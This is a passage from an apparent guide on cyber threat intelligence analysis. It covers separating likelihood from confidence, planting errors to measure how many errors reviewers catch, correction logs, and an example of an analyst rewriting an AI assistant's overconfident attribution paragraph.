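On the second test, after the training, analysts still gave the biased answer to more than a third of the questions on average. Every participant got the training, so practice with the first test may explain some of the improvement, although the researchers limited this by varying which set of questions came first. The second test also took place the same day. Heerma van Voss and colleagues cite earlier research in which the benefits of such training carried over to real decisions, but their own experiment couldn't show that.

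Both groups thought they were less biased than the average person, and their opinions of themselves were unrelated to their scores. A manager therefore can't find out who needs the training by asking people how biased they are.

### Stating likelihood and confidence separately

Likelihood is the chance that Group A carried out the attack. Confidence is how much the analyst trusts the basis for that estimate. She might put Group A at 75% because of one vendor's report about the malware, or because of many independent clues that point in different directions. A single new report could change the first estimate much more than the second. An analyst who has to give both likelihood and confidence must think about how much evidence she has.

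ICD 203 bans putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, to avoid confusion. A sentence like "we assess with high confidence that Group A was likely responsible" leaves many readers unsure whether the analyst is certain. Following the rule takes one extra sentence. The rule matters more when an assistant drafts the text, because the assistant may produce "high confidence" only because the phrase is common in threat reports.

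It isn't clear that the rule works. The National Intelligence University, which educates US intelligence staff, criticised confidence levels in a 2019 paper that the government released in 2024. Agencies all based the levels mainly on the quality of the sources, but they disagreed on whether to also weigh the number of assumptions or the difficulty of the question. Analysts seemed to choose "moderate" for most products, and the 2015 rule about separate sentences hadn't ended the confusion.

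The paper also notes that the two measures aren't fully independent. An analyst can sensibly write, with moderate confidence, that one country will "probably" invade another tomorrow, but not that an invasion is almost certain with low confidence, because an analyst with such a poor basis for the judgment couldn't be almost certain. The paper considers better guidance, a new definition, replacing confidence levels, or leaving them alone, and asks readers to choose.

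A CTI team could avoid much of this by writing the reason for its confidence level instead of relying on the label. "Our confidence is low because we have two days of logs and one malware match" is useful even to a reader who has never seen a definition of "low". The team can also use it to decide what to collect next.

### Planted errors and correction logs

None of these checks tells a team how many errors its reviewers miss. To find out, somebody can plant known errors in some drafts and count how many the reviewers catch. In an invented example, a CTI team plants 20 errors over six months, and reviewers catch 14, or 70%. They also find seven real errors. If real errors are as hard to find as planted ones, the number of real errors was about

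7 × 20 / 14 = 10

so about three got through. With only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%, which would put the number missed between one and eight. This is imprecise, but it is much better than assuming that the reviewers found everything.

The planted errors have to resemble real ones. In the annotation experiment with emissions tables, people caught most swapped digits but missed most errors that they needed knowledge of the rules to spot. A team that plants only wrong file hashes would get a misleadingly high score. It should also present a shared tool as unique to one group in some drafts and leave out an important clue in others.

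Planting suspects takes effort, and one might reach a customer if nobody removes it in time. Old cases are safer to use than live ones. Reviewers should know in general that tests happen, or they may feel tricked and stop cooperating. Neither the phishing trial nor the emissions experiment tested whether planting suspects regularly makes reviewers more careful.

Keeping a correction log takes less work. The team saves the assistant's draft and the final report, then notes what changed and why. After a few months, the team may find that the assistant often omits servers or overstates confidence. The university researchers compared their companion's drafts with the analysts' reports in much the same way.

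The correction log includes only the errors that someone found. Few corrections could mean that the drafts are good or that reviewers have stopped reading them. Planting errors in some drafts helps to show which is true. Managers should also avoid blaming analysts for making many corrections, because people who expect blame will correct errors without logging them or leave them in.

When somebody proves an attribution wrong, which is rare, the team can check the log to see whether the name came from the assistant, a vendor or a colleague.

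### One paragraph, reviewed

Suppose the freight company's analyst asks her assistant to draft the attribution paragraph for the board, and it produces this:

> We assess with high confidence that Group A almost certainly carried out the attack. The intruder used Group A's malware, as three vendors have independently confirmed, and kept Group A's office hours. The email went only to shipping companies, which shows that Group A wanted trade secrets. There is no evidence of any other actor.

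The paragraph is clear and sounds professional. A colleague reads the case file first and writes down her own estimate of 45% for Group A, 45% for Group B and 10% for somebody else. Then she reads the draft and opens its sources.

| Words in the draft | What the reviewer finds | What she changes |
|---|---|---|
| **"almost certainly" and "high confidence"** | The evidence supports neither, and they share a sentence | She gives a lower likelihood and a separate confidence level with reasons |
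| **"Group A's malware"** | Group B uses it too | She names both groups |
| **"three vendors have independently confirmed"** | Two of the posts rely on the third | She cites only the original report |
| **"kept Group A's office hours"** | The logs cover two days, and the hours fit a whole time zone | She gives the hours and leaves out the interpretation |
| **"only to shipping companies"** | The company knows of three recipients, and there may be others | She gives the number |
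| **"wanted trade secrets"** | Thieves could also use cargo records to choose what to steal | She deletes the motive |
| **"no evidence of any other actor"** | The server's hosting company is popular with criminals | She adds the server and the alternative |

Her version reads:

> The intruder used malware that Vendor X's report links to Group A, a state-backed espionage group. Group B, a criminal gang, uses the same malware, and the intruder's server was at a hosting company popular with criminals. The intruder was active between 06:00 and 15:00 UTC on two days. We know of three recipients of the email, all shipping companies. We judge that there is a roughly even chance that Group A carried out the attack, and about the same chance that Group B did. Another group is very unlikely to have been responsible. Our confidence is low because this judgement rests mainly on one shared tool and one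 server. We assume that nobody planted either clue. An attempt to sell the cargo records would make Group B more likely. An assistant drafted this assessment, and an analyst checked each claim against its source and rewrote the conclusion.

The new version is more than twice as long, and the head of security may find it disappointing. It is still useful because it gives the company a reason both to warn its depots about cargo theft and to look for an intruder who wants to stay in the network. The board can also see what would change the judgement.

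If the reviewer had only traced the draft's claims to their sources, she would have corrected the claims about the vendors and the office hours but might have left Group A as the only suspect. The draft didn't mention a server, and she noticed the omission because she had read the case file first.
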